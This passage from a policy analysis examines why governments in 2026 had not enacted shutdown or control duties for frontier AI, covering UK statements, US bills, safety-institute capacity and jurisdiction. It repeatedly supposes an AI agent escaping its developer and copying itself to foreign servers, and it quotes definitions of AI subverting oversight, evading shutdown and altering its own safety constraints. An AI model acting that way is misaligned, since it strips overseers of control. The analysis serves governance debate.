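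The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed, and those that use other people's work without permission mainly risk a civil lawsuit. In the closest case to reach the English courts, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. British copyright law therefore offers little protection against a model trained abroad. Even a successful lawsuit would compensate photographers or publishers but would not stop a running agent.

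Narayan's tone changed within days. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the risk of serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions was growing. He announced that officials were planning responses to such incidents and said that the government could not rely solely on developers to manage the risks. He thus acknowledged the risk that matters for a shutdown duty, which is that agents may not follow their instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict what he said in July, because an agent that ignores its instructions is much more likely than human extinction.

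In the same statement, Narayan said that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance by having organizations report near misses. The bill, already before the House of Lords, sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment leaves the details to later regulations, on which the government will consult industry.

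Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalize those that refuse. Smith accepted that the risks were real but objected that Parliament would have only about one day to examine the clause. The other objection was that Britain depends on foreign models, whose developers might delay releases there to avoid the rules.

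If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it fully, the UK will have a binding process duty that covers some frontier developers. But a developer comes within the bill as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company relies on its model, and the company with the escaped agent might have no such customer. Telecompaper describes the amendment as a response to cyber security incidents, so the regulations may cover little beyond hacking.

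The Commons committee that had questioned Narayan in July, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was moving faster than the government. On 13 October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of four leading developers. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) links the inquiry to resignations, whistleblower testimony and warnings from security officials. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

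Five weeks later came the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It warns that the risks of misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks may outpace the country's ability to understand and reduce them, and it identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Several of them would matter to the company with the escaped agent:

- No law requires developers to report incidents.
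- No law gives the government access to models, or has anyone independent verify what developers say about safety.
- Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Incident reporting would be a process duty, and a power to halt deployment would be half of a control duty. The third item goes beyond the European Commission's power of recall because it concerns models not yet on the market. The committee's heading for this item includes the words "enforceable containment".

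The committee has 11 members from three parties, which makes its report better evidence of opinion in Parliament than a letter from people who chose to sign. Its members had also heard far more about the subject than most MPs. The report does not bind the government, which by convention has two months to answer. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed the next day's debate, called by an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru who wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems. A debate of that kind cannot change the law.

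Burnham then stated the belief more strongly than any of his ministers had, telling a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Another concerns openness about risks and incidents, and a third concerns checks by independent experts. Burnham wants to negotiate the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

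By early December, the prime minister and the AI minister had both said publicly that AI might act outside human control, but the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Lord Harper had complained in June that Parliament could still be discussing an AI law in seven years. Ministers may have needed more time, because Coxon had resigned less than three months earlier. But the government drafted its cyber amendment within about a week of announcing that it was considering one, so it could act quickly when it wanted to and a suitable bill was available.

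Over two years, the government became less willing to legislate as official concern about the risk grew, which makes doubt about the risk an even weaker explanation for the lack of binding rules. Labour promised such rules only a few months after the Lords committee had called existential fears exaggerated. By May 2026 the government's programme no longer included the promise, although its own officials were by then warning of existential harm.

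Burnham's preference for an international agreement fits the competition explanation better, since an agreement would bind rival countries too. He may also think a British law would achieve little against models built elsewhere. He could have either reason without doubting the danger.

Public statements can misrepresent what politicians believe. A prime minister who thinks the risk remote may still warn about it, because voters are worried and a warning is easy to give. The British record also cannot show what lawmakers in Tokyo or Astana believed when they wrote their laws, so doubt about the risk may still have influenced them.

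### Bills in Congress

Some members of the US Congress worried about loss of control well before the incidents of 2026. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. Their bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without joining would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

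The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include an AI system subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, pursuing goals its designers did not intend, or changing its own safety constraints without permission. The escaped agent would meet this definition before it had hurt anyone, which makes the bill broader than the incident rules in California's SB 53. Developers must meet a strong process duty before they can release a model, but the bill does not require them to build a way to shut it down.

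A draft by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar combines a duty of care for developers with a power to block releases. That power is better suited to preventing misuse than escape, because a model can escape before it is released. The draft would have helped with the escaped agent only if the duty of care also covered what developers do with their models internally.

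The strictest proposal came after the September incidents. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, presented a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until guidelines are in place, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

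Fear of losing control clearly motivates this bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the wider American and British campaign for a ban to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The pause is the part of the bill most relevant to the escaped agent, because it would apply to advanced AI below superintelligence. However, it would cover only future development, so a developer that had already built such an agent would still need a separate way to stop it.

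Sanders wanted the subject to play a part in the midterm elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). The sponsors of these three proposals include both Sanders and Hawley, so concern about powerful AI is not confined to one party, but it has not yet produced a law. Democrats won the midterms in November, but bills that the old Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his recommendations to Congress oppose creating a new federal body to write AI rules, such as the department Sanders proposes.

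## Whether governments lacked the expertise or the jurisdiction to legislate

Governments need experts to write safeguards against loss of control and an agency to check whether developers comply. If a shortage of such experts explains why few AI laws require these safeguards, the governments with the most technical staff should have gone furthest in requiring them. British ministers have also argued that a British law may not reach the leading developers, because most of them are American or Chinese.

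### How missing expertise could weaken a law

Drafters of a safeguard law have to define loss of control clearly enough for a company to know when it has happened, and an agency has to check whether companies comply. Legislators also have to judge what companies tell them, and IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that US policymakers are badly placed to do so. Companies keep much of what they know about their models secret because of competition, and the briefings that policymakers get are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". A legislator who is told that a shutdown requirement is infeasible may have no easy way to verify this.

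Defining loss of control is the smallest of these difficulties, because the EU Code of Practice and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both define it and other legislatures can copy those definitions.

The limits of testing make compliance harder to check. Evaluators can measure what a model can do under test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, studies how well models can copy themselves and evade attempts to control them. A model that copies itself in a test clearly has the ability, but evaluators learn much less from a failure, because performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work. IFP explains that evaluators must try different set-ups to find a model's highest ability, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether a faulty question caused a failure. Testing for backdoors, which are hidden triggers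 that change a model's behaviour, is still an open research problem. A test of ability also does not show whether a model would try to escape in real use, especially if it can tell that it is being watched.

No regulator could therefore certify that a model will never escape. But a shutdown duty is simpler to check, because it only requires a company to be able to stop the copies on its own servers. An inspector could ask the company to rehearse a shutdown and time it. Checking that the company had not missed any copies would take good engineers, but they would not have to solve an open research problem. Lack of expertise is a better reason for leaving out a duty to prove a model safe than for leaving out a duty to be able to switch it off.

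### Capacity compared with legislation

The British institute has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently had "Super Intelligence" added to its name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). IFP puts its funding at about $15 million including a loan, and estimates that it would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress to raise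 the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The update describes work on hacking, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress, but doesn't mention loss of control.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that the office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people across two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027. That would bring them to about 111 people, still fewer than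 the minimum of 160 supervisors for general-purpose AI that the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends by 2030.

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore all set up AI safety institutes in 2024. The three American states have instead given new duties to existing departments or to private auditors.

| Jurisdiction | Technical capacity | Law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office: over 140 staff in 2026, with 71 people in the two units above in August | Process duty; power to restrict or recall a model |
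| UK | AI Security Institute: £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff; another £120 million promised in October 2026 | No statute |
| US, federal | Center for AI Standards and Innovation: $10 million a year in November 2026 | No statute; the reporting duty of 2023 ended in January 2025 |
| California | Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | Process duty that names the risk |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, from January 2027 |
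| Illinois | Private auditors check compliance from 2028 | The same, with an outside audit |
| South Korea | Safety institute since November 2024; the science ministry enforces the law | General process duty |
| Japan | Safety institute since 2024 | No binding duty on developers |
| Canada | Safety institute since 2024 | No statute; AIDA lapsed in January 2025 |
| Singapore | Safety institute since 2024 | No known frontier AI statute |

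The governments with the most expertise in AI have not gone furthest in regulating it. Britain has one of the world's leading AI testing bodies but no law on frontier AI. California has such a law, but the reports it requires go to an office that mainly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The EU has both a law and experts, but it hired the experts after writing the law. Negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act when the Commission created the AI Office. In 2025 the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

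A legislature can also use outside experts, since it needs advice only for the months it takes to write a law, whereas an agency needs staff for years to enforce one. California had the expert group that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and the Commission relied on independent experts to draft the Code of Practice. A small country could do the same, or copy a text that others have already debated.

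Governments may also lack expertise because they don't plan to regulate, and so have little reason to pay for inspectors. The American centre seems to be an example. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

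Some lawmakers in Washington do support the centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI has also called for more money for the centre. The United States can afford this, given that it builds F-35 fighter jets, so a shortage of expertise there is largely a political choice.

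### Expertise without powers in Britain

The British government chose to build expertise rather than regulate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces a preference for waiting to 2016, when a House of Commons committee decided that AI needed further study before regulation. After ChatGPT appeared, the government founded the AI Safety Institute but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The institute then became part of the argument against a law, as in Narayan's July 2026 evidence to the Business and Trade Committee.

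In the same evidence, Narayan called Britain's voluntary access to models "very tenuous". The MP Charlie Maynard had told him that the institute could not verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period had been shortened. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail. If Maynard was right, the institute lacked time and access, which a statute could have provided, more than it lacked skill.

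In Britain, the regulators with legal powers lack expertise in AI. At least 13 have responsibilities for AI and none specializes in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A witness in a transcript published by UK Parliament called them "not well resourced or empowered to address AI". The government's policy of regulating AI at the point of use depends on these regulators, while the people who understand frontier models work at an institute with no enforcement powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, which could combine expertise with legal powers if it recruited from the institute.

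### Leaving the details to someone else

Legislators who don't understand a technology can impose a general duty and leave the details to others. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code of Practice explains how they can do so. South Korea's parliament left even the computing threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree.

The Korean case also shows the drawbacks of delegation. Lee (2026) writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the science ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but did not release it until 8 September, only four months before the Act took effect. The definition of "high-impact" AI was still unclear, and in a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Delegation had moved the difficult questions from parliament to a ministry that also struggled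 with them. But the law passed, and the ministry can improve the details without new legislation.

A legislature could treat a control duty the same way. The statute would require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model that it controls, and an agency would decide how quickly the developer must do this and how to test it. Lawmakers would not need to understand how a data centre works, which seriously weakens the claim that a lack of expertise kept shutdown duties out of the law.

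However, delegation works only if the agency can do the job. An agency can receive and file a safety framework without knowing much about AI, but to enforce a shutdown duty, it has to inspect the shutdown mechanism. If it can also order a shutdown, it may have to decide within hours whether to cut off a model that hospitals rely on. Legislators who doubt that their agency could manage this have good reason to require only disclosure. California leaves the design of safeguards to companies, which are better informed, and Illinois relies on private auditors. Lee finds that South Korea's required assessments and paperwork focus on process and do little to check whether the resulting systems are safe.

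This version of the explanation is much more convincing, but California's records count against it. The legislature removed the proposed expert agency from SB 1047 but kept the shutdown duty. In SB 53, a shortage of auditors only delayed the audit requirement, and opposition to the bill led to its removal. Weak expertise therefore seems to have delayed some duties and made others easier to attack, but the decision to remove them had other causes.

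### Whether a law could reach developers abroad

Narayan also made an argument that doesn't depend on expertise. He told the committee that the government is limited in what it can do because none of the companies whose models the institute tests is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. He added that Parliament has "no statutory ambit" over the increasingly capable models that Chinese developers release openly. Ritchie and colleagues argue that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

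In February 2026, senior figures from Meta and Microsoft appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that industry leaders considered international rules essential for the safety of advanced AI. They may well be right, though negotiations between governments also give companies more time before new rules apply.

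The jurisdiction argument is strongest for emergency orders. If an AI agent escaped the control of an American company with servers in Texas, a British order to switch off those servers would work only if the company or an American court cooperated. Once the agent had copied itself to servers in several other countries, no single government would have jurisdiction over all of them. The argument is also strong for models whose weights anyone can download, because banning their sale would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

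The argument that governments lack jurisdiction is weaker for duties that apply before anything goes wrong, because a government can make them a condition of doing business in its market. Britain, for example, could require developers to demonstrate a shutdown mechanism before selling to British customers, wherever their servers are. Such a condition would miss models that a company uses only internally, and some developers might delay releases or stay away. But the government would have bargaining power over the developer of a model already on sale in Britain.

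EU law already applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and it allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Since August 2026, companies have had to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to their models, according to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, whom Pisonero Hernández quotes. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, yet it now has a legal right to some of the information and access that companies give Britain voluntarily. That right does not guarantee access to a model before its release, which is what Narayan values most.

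South Korea's law also applies to some foreign AI companies, which must appoint a domestic agent or risk a fine of only about $20,000. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum would be $600 million, some 30,000 times as much. A mid-sized country can therefore write a law that applies to foreign companies, but a company could treat a fine as small as South Korea's as a minor expense. The National Assembly could address this weakness by raising the fine.

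Narayan's account of where the companies are is also open to question. Ritchie and colleagues note that Google DeepMind is based in London, even if its parent company is American and trains its models elsewhere. A British law could place duties on DeepMind's managers and staff in London. By October the government was less pessimistic about its jurisdiction, and proposed the amendment to the cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The next month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further and listed the lack of a power to stop a model among the gaps in British law.

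Lack of jurisdiction does not explain why the places where most frontier models are built have no control duties. California could enforce such a duty against companies based in the state, and the federal government could do so across the country, but neither has enacted one. China has full authority over its own developers but only recommends circuit breakers. Vietnam has no frontier developers, yet it gave its authorities the power to suspend AI systems. Doubts about enforcement abroad may have discouraged ministers in Britain and other countries without large AI companies of their own.
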